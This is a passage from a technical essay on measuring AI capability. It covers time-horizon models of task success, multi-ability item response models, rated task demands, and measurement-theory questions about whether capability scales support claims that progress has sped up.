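The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler explanation of why success falls with task length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake during each minute that the task would take a person. A long task might consist of many steps, for example, and failing any one of them might ruin the whole. The success rate then falls by half with every additional T minutes of task length, like the amount of a radioactive substance over time:

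P = 2^(−t/T).

The half-life T is the 50% horizon. No separate slope is needed, because T determines the horizon at every other reliability threshold:

horizon at p = T × log₂(1/p).

For GPT-5, the two curves agree at 50% but differ at higher thresholds:

| Reliability threshold | Horizon, logistic curve | Horizon, constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
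| 90% | 9 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 99% | 29 seconds | 2 minutes |

Ord's model predicts higher success rates than the logistic curve on short tasks and lower rates on long ones. It gives GPT-5 less than a 1% chance of completing a 16-hour task, compared with 17% for the logistic curve. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

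Ord's model assumes a constant failure rate, which implies that a model's 80% horizon should be about a third as long as its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were only a sixth to a quarter as long, which seems to count against Ord's model. But they estimated the horizons by fitting logistic curves, and failures on easy tasks can flatten those curves. METR later found that other reasonable curves raised the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100% and lowered their 50% horizons by up to 35%. Changes that large would be more than enough to account for the difference from Ord's prediction.

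METR also tried a more flexible version, the Weibull curve:

P = 2^(−(t/T)^k).

Ord's model is the Weibull curve with k = 1. If k is below 1, the chance of failure per minute falls as a task goes on. The Weibull curve predicted results on unseen task families about as well as METR's usual logistic curve did, so the two shapes are hard to distinguish with these data. GPT-5's published 50% and 80% horizons would require a k of about 0.67.

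A k below 1 can come from a mix of task types, even if agents don't become more careful as they work. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate on each of two kinds of task, with a half-life of 30 minutes on one and eight hours on the other. If half of the tasks are of each kind, its 50% horizon across all tasks is about 90 minutes and its 80% horizon about 20 minutes, a ratio of 4.5. Its successes on long tasks come mostly from the kind with the eight-hour half-life.

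Repeated attempts provide stronger evidence that tasks differ in this way. METR currently runs each agent six times on each task. GPT-5 got the same result all six times on about two thirds of tasks near two hours long, but would have done so on only about 3% if every run had an independent 50% chance of success. Across 26 AI models, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of runs were unanimous, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. A constant failure rate might still describe an agent's average over many tasks, but it does little to predict whether trying a particular task again will help.

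### Quick for people but hard for machines

Some tasks take people very little time but are difficult for AI. Epoch AI gives the example of OSWorld, a test of simple computer use. People solved about 73% of its tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds, when the best AI systems solved little more than 40%. Conversely, AI systems can find a piece of information within seconds in texts that would take most people days to read.

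The second kind of case arises partly because human time depends on both how hard the work is and how much of it there is. METR tries to exclude work that is merely long. It counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at once, and it treats searching a huge document the same way. This keeps the scale closer to difficulty but also removes some of the work at which AI has the largest advantage.

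Familiarity with the code explains some of the opposite cases. One problem from METR's own code was to add simple comments to ten files. The maintainers did it in less than five minutes, but AI models failed all of their attempts, about 30 in total. A contractor took more than an hour and a half, so the task was quick only for people who already knew the code.

Changing a task can even make it harder for people and easier for a model. Kwa and colleagues had people and OpenAI's o1 look for a fact in a collection of documents, then replaced the informative file names with meaningless ones and made the question less specific. The average human time rose from 24 minutes to 53, while o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original question mentioned the "AR report", but the file's name used "ARA", so o1 often searched for the exact phrase, failed to find it and guessed. Without the misleading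 clue, o1 searched more widely.

Kwa and colleagues scored tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation is new or whether the agent can waste a limited resource, to find out what makes tasks difficult besides the time they take people. Each additional kind lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points among tasks of the same length. They also measured how much better or worse each model did on each task than the task's length predicted. These differences had an average correlation of 0.38 between models, so tasks that were unexpectedly hard for one model tended to be unexpectedly hard for others. Human time predicted difficulty especially poorly for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian found that the longer tasks in this range were hardly any harder for AI than the shorter ones.

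## Profiles of several abilities instead of one number

A task can be hard for more than one reason. Working out a drug dose from a patient's notes takes medical knowledge, arithmetic and enough attention to find the right numbers. If an agent fails, a single difficulty value doesn't show which of these it lacks. Some item response models therefore estimate several abilities for each agent, which together make up its profile.

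### Can one ability make up for another?

A model with several abilities needs a rule for combining them. In a compensatory model they add up, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. For two abilities θ₁ and θ₂,

P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d),

where d is the item's difficulty, and a₁ and a₂ are weights for how much each ability matters on that item. In a non-compensatory model the agent has to clear a separate hurdle for each ability, and the chances multiply:

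P = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂).

Suppose the drug-dose problem needs only medical knowledge and arithmetic, with a₁ = a₂ = 1 and b₁ = b₂ = 0. If d is 1.86, both models give the same chance of success to Agent F, which has an ability of 1 in each subject. They disagree about Agent E, which knows a lot of medicine but is bad at arithmetic:

| | Medical knowledge | Arithmetic | Chance, compensatory | Chance, non-compensatory |
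|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent E | 4 | −2 | 53% | 12% |
| Agent F | 1 | 1 | 53% | 53% |

If E kept learning medicine, its chance of answering correctly would approach 100% in the compensatory model. In the non-compensatory model, the weakest relevant ability limits that chance, so it could never rise above 12%, E's chance of getting the arithmetic right.

Either rule can be right, depending on the item. A student who has forgotten a formula can sometimes derive it, so reasoning can make up for missing knowledge. But medical knowledge can't make up for being unable to do long division.

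### The same fit with different axes

In compensatory models, the data also can't determine what the abilities are. If an agent has an ability of 3 in mathematics and 1 in language, and an item has weights of 1 and 0.2, the weighted sum is 3.2. The same agent can be described by the sum of its two abilities, 4, and their difference, 2. If the item's new weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the weighted sum is still 3.2.

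This conversion works for every agent and item, since the new weights are half the sum and half the difference of the old ones. The predictions stay the same, so both versions fit any data equally well, and no test result could show whether agents "really" have a mathematical and a linguistic ability or a general ability and a leaning towards mathematics. On a graph, the conversion turns the axes by 45 degrees and changes their units, but any other angle would work too. Epoch AI's general component and "Claudiness" are likewise a general ability and a leaning.

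Researchers can settle on one set of axes by convention, for example by forbidding negative weights or requiring certain items to depend on only one ability. In the non-compensatory model, they can't turn the axes freely because doing so changes the product, but this model tends to be harder to fit. Researchers can also define the abilities in words before looking at any results.

### Eighteen scales defined in words

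*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) defined 18 scales in this way. A revised version appeared in *Nature* in 2026 under the same title.

Eleven of the scales cover general capabilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling other people's minds. Five cover knowledge, from the natural sciences to everyday facts. Of the other two, one measures how unusual an item is and the other measures its volume, which depends on how long a competent person would need to read and complete it. Ten simple additions have more volume than one, but they don't require more quantitative reasoning. Human working time, the basis of METR's measure, is therefore only one of the 18 demands here.

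Each scale has a rubric that describes levels from 0, for no demand, to 5+, with three example items per level. For example, a story might describe Sally putting a marble in a basket and Anne moving it while Sally is away. Asking where Sally will look for the marble might be level 4 for modelling minds, but it is level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A separate number records how hard it is to guess the answer.

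The language model GPT-4o applied each of the 18 rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings.

Five of the authors checked these ratings by rating 50 items per scale, with three people rating each item. They used an agreement index that equals 1 if the raters agree perfectly and 0 if their ratings vary as much as random ones. Researchers usually count 0.7 as good. The human raters' agreement averaged 0.83 and ranged from 0.70 for knowledge of social science to 0.91 on several scales. They then discussed their larger disagreements and compared the resulting consensus with GPT-4o's ratings. Agreement between the two averaged 0.86 and was at least 0.75 on every scale.

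On a scale with six levels, an index of 0.86 corresponds to a typical gap of about one level between two ratings. That is good enough to tell easy items from hard ones, but not to reliably tell level 3 from level 4. The human raters had worked on the project, so people with only the rubrics might agree less.

### From ratings to abilities

Zhou and colleagues measure an ability by plotting a model's success rate against the level of demand on one scale. This plot is an agent characteristic curve, with rated demands as the measure of difficulty. Most items make several demands at once, so a model might fail a science question because of the logic in it. At each level of the chosen scale, they therefore use only items whose other demands are no higher than that level.

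For Llama-3.1-405B and knowledge of natural science, this leaves 3,785 of the 16,108 items. The ability is the area under a logistic curve fitted to the success rates, which is roughly the difficulty level at which the model succeeds half the time. Llama's ability is 4.3. Adding many copies of the hardest items would lower its average accuracy but not its ability.

This selection doesn't fully isolate one ability. An item at level 4 in science can also be at level 4 in logic, so a model with weak logic may get too low a score for science. The size of the error depends on which items are in the test. The top of the scale is also uncertain, because the test has few good items at level 5 or above. The fit includes an artificial point at level 20 with a success rate of zero, and this point has half the total weight. Ability estimates above 5 therefore depend partly on where the researchers put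 it.

The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The share of items they solved ranged from 10% for Babbage-002 to 84% for o1. Larger models had more knowledge. Reasoning models had higher quantitative and logical abilities and were also better at modelling minds, although only about 300 items tested this last ability.

The profiles can explain why a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters scored 61.8% on OlymMATH Easy, a set of competition problems, and 59.1% on GPQA, even though GPQA requires easier reasoning. GPQA also requires a lot of scientific knowledge. Such mixtures of demands are common, and by the criteria of Zhou and colleagues, none of the 20 benchmarks both covered a good range of the abilities it was supposed to measure and kept other demands low. Sorting benchmarks under labels such as "reasoning" is therefore an unreliable way to weight domains, since a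 reasoning score may partly measure knowledge.

### Predicting success on new tasks

The simplest way to use a profile is to compare each ability with the matching demand. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 and an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict that the system will fail because its second ability is 2 and the item demands 4. Comparing totals would instead predict success, since the abilities add up to 9 and the demands to 5.

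For their main predictions, they used a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees. For each AI model, they trained it to predict success from an item's 18 demands and the number for guessing. They compared it with a random forest that used numerical summaries of the words in the question, and with a LLaMA model trained to predict success from the full text.

The table gives the chance that a predictor rates a randomly chosen success as more likely than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5, and so would predicting the model's average accuracy for every item.

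| Items to predict | Rated demands | Word summaries | Trained LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Items from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Items from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings did no better than the trained LLaMA model, but on new benchmarks their predicted probabilities were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 11 and 12 points for the alternatives. Predictions were worse for some of the strongest models. The prediction score for o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, perhaps because the data had too few items that were hard for it.

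These results support the demand ratings more than the ability profiles, because the random forest didn't use the ability estimates. They also don't show that prediction requires all 18 scales, since using six of them worked about as well. The comparison doesn't test how well a single difficulty number would have done, because the alternative methods all worked from the question's text.

### Rated demands and inferred difficulty

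Unlike difficulty inferred from results, GPT-4o's difficulty ratings can cover items that no one has attempted, and they stay the same when new agents are added to the data. Likewise, Llama's ability of 4.3 doesn't depend on how the other 14 models did.

The difficulty levels still depend on judgments about people. To make levels comparable across scales, Zhou and colleagues wrote the rubrics using the rule of thumb that each additional level should make people who can solve the item about ten times rarer. You would need a group of about 1,000 people to be 95% sure of including someone who can solve a level 3 item, and about 100,000 for level 5. No one tested groups of this size, so the levels depend on the researchers' sense of how rare a skill is and on how GPT-4o applied the rubrics. Another rater might apply them differently.

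Unlike ratings, inferred difficulty also picks up whatever makes an item hard, including things nobody thought of. In METR's document search, a slight mismatch between the question and a file name misled o1. A rubric for attention or reasoning would probably miss this problem, but the models' failures would reveal it.

### Four axes for models and people

Comparing people and AI models on the same tests shows most clearly why one ability isn't enough. People do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles like those in ARC-AGI and often little better than chance on GPQA, while many AI models show the reverse. An item response model with a single ability can't reproduce this pattern, because whoever has more of that ability must have a higher expected score on every benchmark.

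A 2026 extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index therefore gives every test-taker four abilities. It includes nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, and uses a compensatory model with positive weights. The names of the axes come from the benchmarks that depend most purely on each one:

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best AI models in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI-2 | Probably above average adults, below experts |
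| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks such as those in SWE-Bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | Older tests such as BoolQ | Unclear, since few recent models have taken them |

The test of fit left out individual scores and predicted them from the rest. The four-axis version did far better than a single-axis version, with a total log score about 1,000 higher and a margin of error of 33. One ability is clearly too few to describe this mixture of people and AI models. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from including people, so it is weaker evidence about AI models alone.

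The evidence for these particular four axes is weaker than the evidence that one axis is too few. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and the average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. At first, repeated runs of the fitting program produced different axes. The results became consistent only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists on every axis and that new releases in a model family tend to improve. With three axes, the results differed between runs even under these assumptions.

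With four axes, four of the ten runs still placed the human groups much lower on the agentic axis, and those four fitted the data as well as the others. In those runs, AI overtakes people sooner. A non-compensatory version of the model never converged.

Among AI models alone, a single number can still summarise most of the variation in benchmark scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that one component explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. On a set of four benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92% for models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% for models released from late 2024 onwards. However, the later group had only four models, as Krakauer acknowledges. With so few, even unrelated scores would typically produce a first component that explains about 60% of the variation, so the fall is weak evidence that models are becoming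 more specialised.

### Two kinds of planning

What looks like one skill may also depend on several abilities. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine open AI models on 1,040 planning problems of eight kinds. Each model attempted the problems by answering directly, by reasoning first, and by keeping notes in files. Huang and colleagues treated each pairing of model and method as a separate test-taker, for a total of 27.

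They concluded that planning involves two abilities. One, which they call operational reasoning, is working out which actions are possible now and what those actions would change. The other, structural enumeration, is working out whether a situation could ever arise, or what every successful plan must pass through. Operational reasoning improved greatly in larger models and when models reasoned before answering, but structural enumeration hardly improved.

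They compared models with one to four abilities using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which falls with a closer fit and rises with extra parameters. They also hid some of the results and measured each model's loss in predicting them. Lower values are better on both measures.

| Statistical model | AIC | Loss on hidden results | Hidden results predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ability | 21,245 | 0.357 | 84.7% |
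| Two, compensatory | 23,033 | 0.353 | 84.7% |
| Two, non-compensatory | 20,978 | 0.325 | 86.1% |
| Four, non-compensatory | 24,773 | 0.319 | 86.3% |

The non-compensatory model with two abilities has the best AIC, but it predicts only slightly better than the one-ability model. On average, it gave the actual result a probability of about 72%, compared with 70% for the one-ability model.

Huang and colleagues infer that strength in one kind of planning can't fully make up for weakness in the other. The comparison doesn't show this, because their compensatory model has no separate weights for each item. It uses

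P = σ(θ₁ + θ₂ − d),

so only the sum of the two abilities matters, and that sum is a single number. This is the Rasch model with unnecessary parameters, and it could hardly have beaten a model with one ability. A fair test would let some items depend more on θ₁ and others more on θ₂.

The published values of the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), another measure of fit, are also doubtful. The BIC's penalty grows with the sample size, and these values imply a sample of nine, the number of AI models. With all 27 test-takers, the BIC would be about 22,656 for one ability and 23,801 for two, which favours one ability. The AIC and the hidden results still favour two.

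In an experiment, Huang and colleagues gave a Qwen model a correct list of everything that could become true in a problem. Its accuracy on questions about whether a fact could ever become true rose from 57% to 70%. Irrelevant text of the same length made no difference, and a misleading list made the model much less accurate. When they refitted the model's abilities, structural enumeration had risen, but operational reasoning had not clearly changed.

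However, the same help did little for the other two kinds of structural problem. Accuracy went from 54% to 52% on finding facts that must be true at some point in every plan, and from 7% to 10% on finding actions that can never become possible. So planning plausibly involves more than one ability, but it's less clear that the three kinds of structural problem depend on the same one. The AI models tested also had at most 27 billion parameters, so the leading models may show a different pattern.

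### Turning a profile back into one number

Evaluators can report a profile without deciding how much each ability matters, but anyone who wants to rank agents or choose one still has to decide that. Suppose Agent G has an ability of 5 in reasoning and 2 in knowledge, while Agent H has 3 in both. A company has analysis jobs, which need level 4 reasoning and level 1 knowledge, and reference jobs, which need level 2 reasoning and level 3 knowledge. For simplicity, assume that an agent can do a job if it meets both demands.

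| Rule | Agent G | Agent H |
|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 3.5 | 3 |
| Minimum | 2 | 3 |
| Share of jobs it can do, if 80% are analysis | 80% | 20% |
| Share of jobs it can do, if 20% are analysis | 20% | 80% |

An average depends on which abilities are listed as well as how they are weighted. Zhou and colleagues use three scales for metacognition and critical thinking and one for modelling minds. If all 18 scales had equal weight, the first subject would make up 17% of the total and the second 6%. Similarly, three of the ten domains in the AGI score cover memory.

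The minimum needs no weights, but it treats level 3 in reasoning as equivalent to level 3 in knowledge. An agent could also lose its lead because someone added an ability that its users never need, a weakness the minimum shares with Hibbard's rule that an agent must beat every opponent.

If the weights come from a stated mix of jobs, people can at least check them against the work they want done, but the resulting number applies only to that mix. A company with mostly analysis jobs should choose G and one with mostly reference jobs should choose H, even though both companies compare the same two profiles.

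## Whether equal steps of difficulty are equal

Averaging ability levels assumes that the step from level 2 to level 3 is as big as the step from level 4 to level 5. The area under an agent characteristic curve relies on the same assumption. Whether this makes sense depends on the type of scale. Student and Read (2025), in *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples*, give standard examples of three types:

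- On an ordinal scale, only the order means anything. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by which ones scratch which, so the gap in hardness between 9 and 10 needn't match the gap between 3 and 4.
- On an interval scale, equal differences are equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary. Going from 10°C to 20°C is the same rise as going from 20°C to 30°C, but 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C.
- A ratio scale also has a true zero, so 200 kelvin is twice 100 kelvin.

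The claim that "progress has sped up" compares differences, so it needs at least an interval scale. The claim that one system is "twice as capable" as another needs a ratio scale. Whether "more capable" needs only an order depends on how the score is computed.

### How a square root changes the winner

A new pair of agents, A and B, attempt items with difficulties from 0 to 10. A solves everything up to 5 and nothing harder, while B solves 60% of the items at every level. By area, B leads by 6 to 5. Replacing each difficulty with its square root keeps the items in the same order and changes no answers, but A now leads, with √5 ≈ 2.24 to B's 0.6 × √10 ≈ 1.90.

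In general, replacing difficulty h by g(h) turns the area into

∫ψ(h) g′(h) dh,

so success at difficulty h gets a weight of g′(h). With square roots, this weight is three times as large at difficulty 1 as at difficulty 9. The C-test's rule of giving a series points in proportion to its difficulty does the opposite, and amounts to measuring the area after squaring the difficulties. Choosing a scale is therefore the same as choosing how much each level of difficulty counts.

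Changing the difficulty scale can change which agent wins only if the two agents' curves cross. If one agent does at least as well as the other at every difficulty, the area under its curve is at least as large on any scale.

A fixed success threshold avoids the problem. At 50%, B passes every level and A passes only up to 5. At 80%, A still passes up to 5 and B passes nothing. Neither ranking changes under any rescaling that keeps the items in order. (If testers estimate the threshold from a fitted curve, rescaling can change the fit.)

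Rescaling difficulty does change the gaps between agents. Suppose three successive models have limits of 1, 4 and 9. The gaps are 3 and 5, so progress seems to be speeding up. If we take square roots, the limits become 1, 2 and 3, and progress is steady.

### Using items to compare gaps between agents

Weight doesn't have this problem, because two lumps of clay pressed together weigh as much as the two separate lumps combined. Nobody can press two agents together and check that their abilities add up. In 1964, R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey published a theory that gets round this, called additive conjoint measurement. It needs only the order of some outcome that depends on two things at once, such as a success rate that depends on the agent and the item. In outline:

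1. Rank the success rates of all pairs of agents and items.
2. Look for trade-offs. If a weak agent does as well on item Y as a middling agent does on the harder item X, the gap between the items equals the gap between the agents.
3. If the middling agent also does as well on Y as a strong agent does on X, the gap between weak and middling equals the gap between middling and strong.
4. Check that such comparisons never contradict each other. If they don't, and the agents and items are varied enough, there is a way to assign numbers so that ability minus difficulty reproduces the ranking. Only the zero and the unit remain free, so this is an interval scale.

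Here is an invented example of a contradiction:

| Success rate | Item X | Item Y | Item Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agents | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| Middling agents | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| Strong agents | 50% | 60% | 80% |

Every agent finds X the hardest item and Z the easiest, and stronger agents do better on every item. But weak agents do better on Y than middling agents do on X, so the difference in difficulty between X and Y must be larger than the difference in ability between weak and middling agents. Likewise, middling agents do better on Z than strong agents do on Y, so the difference in difficulty between Y and Z must be larger than the difference in ability between middling and strong agents. Together, these imply that weak agents should do better on Z than strong agents do on X. In fact, weak agents score 40% on Z, while strong agents score 50% on X. No set of abilities and difficulties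 could produce this ranking by subtracting difficulty from ability, however the percentages were rescaled. Measurement theorists call the violated rule double cancellation.

In the Rasch model, the logarithm of the odds of success is ability minus difficulty, so the true success rates always follow this rule. *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* (Perline, Wright and Wainer, 1979) therefore presents the model as a version of conjoint measurement that allows for chance. The general theory doesn't fix in advance how to transform the success rates, whereas the Rasch model always uses log-odds.

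They tried both approaches on records of 490 people released from prison, scored on nine yes-or-no items such as whether they had ever had parole revoked. A program that searched freely for the best transformation gave ability estimates that correlated at 0.997 with those from the Rasch model. But six of the nine items were relatively easier or harder for high scorers than for low scorers, which the Rasch model doesn't allow, so two methods can agree almost perfectly on a scale even when the data don't fully meet the conditions for it.

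Chance can also make consistent data look contradictory. Student and Read studied a method that counts contradictions too large to blame on chance, and compared that count with the one expected from data that truly fit a Rasch model. In simulations, this reliably detected data that didn't fit an interval scale with 1,000 test-takers, but not with 250, so an index that covers a couple of hundred AI models would be hard to check this way. The argument from the Rasch model also doesn't apply to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), because the ECI gives each benchmark its own slope.

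### Michell's objection

The psychologist Joel Michell has long argued that a well-fitting model doesn't show that an attribute is a quantity. Fitting the model assumes that ability is a number and estimates the best value. Heene (2013), in *Additive conjoint measurement and the resistance toward falsifiability in psychology*, takes up the argument and complains that psychologists almost never test this assumption. Heene also reports Andrew Kyngdon's point that if the Rasch model and the three-parameter model both fit the same data, their ability estimates need only agree on the order of the people.

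Michell also describes what he calls the Rasch paradox. If testers could remove all random error, each item would separate agents perfectly, and the results would form a Guttman scale, which gives only an order. The equal steps in the Rasch model therefore come entirely from agents' inconsistent results. It seems odd that better measurement would remove those equal steps.

Klaas Sijtsma replied that a Guttman scale just ignores information about the distances between agents and items. Heene answered that this assumes such distances exist. Michell (2014) maintains in *The Rasch paradox, conjoint measurement, and psychometrics* that the paradox is genuine.

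The paradox affects tests of AI systems in practice, because the size of a log-odds unit depends partly on how varied the tasks are. METR's repeated runs suggest that GPT-5's success rate falls smoothly with task length largely because tasks of the same length differ in how hard they are for GPT-5, not because of luck within each task. If METR chose more uniform tasks, the curve would be steeper, and one unit of log-odds would cover a smaller range of task lengths.

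Others think Michell asks for too much. *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008) accepts that fitting a Rasch model doesn't automatically produce conjoint measurement, but argues that it could in principle. Graves (2003), in *In Pursuit of Rasch Measurement*, points out that any exact claim will fail a sensitive enough test, since no behaviour depends on just one trait. Newton's mechanics fails sensitive tests too, and engineers still use it to build bridges. On this view, the steps only have to be equal enough for the purpose. That seems reasonable, but anyone who claims that the speed of progress has doubled then has to show that the steps are equal enough to support that claim.

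### Four units

The measures of AI ability use different units:

| Unit | What one more unit means | Where the zero is |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds in the Rasch model | 2.72 times the odds of success on every item | Wherever the testers put it, such as the average item |
| ECI point | A twentieth of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 | 130 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Doubling of human time | Tasks that take people twice as long | At whatever length one starts counting, such as one minute |
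| Bit of Kt | Twice as much work for Levin's universal search | An item that the reference machine continues with no hint and a single token |

The effect of one ECI point on success varies by benchmark, raising the odds implied by a model's score by about 8% on WeirdML and 23% on ARC-AGI. Using two anchor models to set the numbers on the scale doesn't establish that the step from 130 to 140 equals the step from 150 to 160.

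Human time has a natural unit and a true zero, so four hours is twice two hours. But equal steps on the logarithmic scale can depend on whose time is measured. If one group of people took twice as long as another on every task, the number of doublings between any two tasks would be the same for both groups. But METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, depending on the task, so switching from one group to the other can change the distance between two tasks by nearly two doublings.

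Log-odds, doublings and bits are logarithms of odds, time and search steps, which all have a true zero. This explains much of the apparent conflict between the steady rise of the ECI and the explosive growth of time horizons. The ECI predicts the logarithm of the time horizon fairly well, so the two graphs show much the same progress on different vertical scales.

### Do bits have a true zero?

Hernández-Orallo goes further and claims that C-test ONE measures ability on a ratio scale in bits. If so, changing the reference machine should change only the size of the unit, as converting from kelvin to rankine does (both start at absolute zero). It shouldn't move the zero, as converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit does.

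The abilities of the twelve models roughly pass this test. Replacing Qwen3-14B as the reference machine with Qwen3-8B multiplies them by about 1.46, and replacing it with Phi-4-reasoning leaves them about the same. Straight lines fitted to the abilities from each pair of machines have intercepts within 7 bits of zero, and the 95% intervals for all three intercepts include zero. Hernández-Orallo presents this as only an empirical check.

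The check may be too easy to pass. Two very weak models have abilities near zero with every machine, which keeps the lines close to the origin. Without them, the intervals still include zero but are wider. The fitting method also adds artificial successes at zero bits to every model's curve, twice as many as there are real items, and these probably pull the lines towards the origin too. Individual items don't follow any common factor, because a new machine can make one item look much harder and another much easier.

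The theory doesn't predict a common factor either. Switching the universal machine changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant. A factor of 1.46 would exceed this limit for sufficiently complex items, because the 46% increase grows with complexity. Adding the same constant to every item's complexity would move the zero of the scale.

The zero also depends on how one counts time. C-test ONE counts tokens, but it could equally count arithmetic operations. A model with 14 billion parameters needs roughly 28 billion operations per token, so counting operations would add 35 bits to every item on the logarithmic scale. Two agents at 70 and 140 bits would move to 105 and 175, so the second would no longer be twice as able as the first, though the gap would still be 70 bits.

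Bits are therefore easier to justify as an interval scale, because each extra bit doubles the work of a universal search. But language models don't search through every possible program, and a model that has learned the relevant pattern might need almost no extra work for an extra bit. Hernández-Orallo suggests comparing the scale with the computing power used in training and answering, which would help to show whether equal steps in bits take equal multiples of computing power in practice.

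The choice of reference machine also matters. On the 28 items that both Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning could certify, each machine's own difficulties predicted its successes better than the other machine's did. The two sets of difficulties predicted the twelve tested models' successes about equally well, with correlations of −0.35 and −0.33. This is mildly reassuring, but the 28 items were among the easiest.

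### Has progress doubled in speed?

Suppose the longest time horizon of any model doubles every seven months. The speed of progress then also doubles every seven months if it is measured in hours, but stays constant if it is measured in doublings. One could also score each model by the date on which some model first reached its level. This scale keeps the models in the same order, but its best score rises by exactly one year per year, however quickly AI improves.

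Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure has the right vertical axis for claims about the speed of AI progress in general. For such claims, the score must correspond closely to what the test measures, which must in turn correspond closely to what people mean by capability. Loose correspondence is enough for ranking models, but not for comparing the sizes of improvements.

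Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If capability rose in proportion to the horizon, this single update would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, the update adds 1.3, compared with 8.2 from a one-minute horizon to Opus 4.5's. Lewis finds measuring in doublings more plausible, partly because the time people need seems to grow exponentially as tasks get harder for them.

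In the ECI, the size of a step depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Going from 99% to 99.9% is 2.3 times as big a step as going from 50% to 73% on a logistic curve, but only 1.2 times as big on a curve based on the normal distribution. Data can sometimes show which curve is better, as when chess ratings switched to the logistic curve because the normal one predicted too few upsets. But benchmark scores near 0% and 100% are noisy, and Lewis notes that a logistic curve and a straight line with cut-off ends fitted the ECI's data almost equally well, with R² values of 0.864 and 0.868.

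Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem, since ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' plain ranks. A larger worry is that people design new benchmarks to suit the current models. The ECI began to rise faster in 2024, when reasoning models appeared along with many new benchmarks that test reasoning. On average, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. METR's suite also combines very short tasks with longer ones, and scores began to rise faster at about the point where models moved from the short tasks to the longer ones. The apparent acceleration on both measures could therefore come partly from the change in tests. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, because progress could really have sped up just as the benchmarks changed.

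The best reply is to make narrower claims. If the doubling time for horizons on a fixed set of software tasks fell from seven months to three and a half, that would be a fact about hours of human work, whether or not anyone can define general capability. Some comparisons require only that the levels be in order. If one company's models reach each level nine months after another's, the lag is nine months on any scale that preserves the order, and an increase in that lag would also be meaningful.

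A more ambitious reply is that temperature once had the same problem. A reader pointed out in a comment on *General capability* that different kinds of thermometer agree exactly only at the points where people have made them agree. Physicists improved their thermometers and theories together, without first knowing the true scale, until thermodynamics gave them a reason to prefer one. Researchers might similarly come to prefer a scale of AI ability on which many separate regularities, such as the effects of computing power and the growth of time horizons, take a simple form. Lewis accepts this possibility but thinks AI is a harder case, because measures of AI ability disagree much more than early thermometers did and there is nothing like the freezing point of water to check them against.

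Lewis suggests that economic measures are the least bad for now, since people care about them directly. Money has a ratio scale, with a true zero and a clear unit, but that doesn't make a trend safe to extrapolate. Another comment on the essay notes that, at its current growth rate, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

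## Does weighting by difficulty remove the need for domain weights?

Scores like "ten squares" or "two hours" contain no domain weights, so it's tempting to conclude that ordering tasks by difficulty makes such weights unnecessary. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. One difficulty scale can hold tasks from every domain.
2. Among tasks of equal difficulty, the mix of domains doesn't matter.
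3. The scale settles how much each level of difficulty should count.
4. So the score needs no domain weights.

Hernández-Orallo makes a weaker claim than this, since his 2014 note still leaves testers to choose the mix of tasks at each difficulty. Doing without domain weights altogether requires the stronger claim.

### Is a proof harder than a social judgement?

Consider two kinds of task. In one, the agent has to prove that the square root of some whole number, such as 7, is irrational. In the other, it reads a short exchange of messages and says whether one person has offended the other. The entries in this table are guesses, not measurements, but they are plausible enough to show the problem:

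| Source of difficulty | Proof | Social judgement | Harder task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of ordinary adults | Few succeed | Most succeed | Proof |
| Results of recent language models | Nearly all succeed | Some fail | Judgement |
| Working time of a skilled person | Five minutes | Half a minute | Proof |
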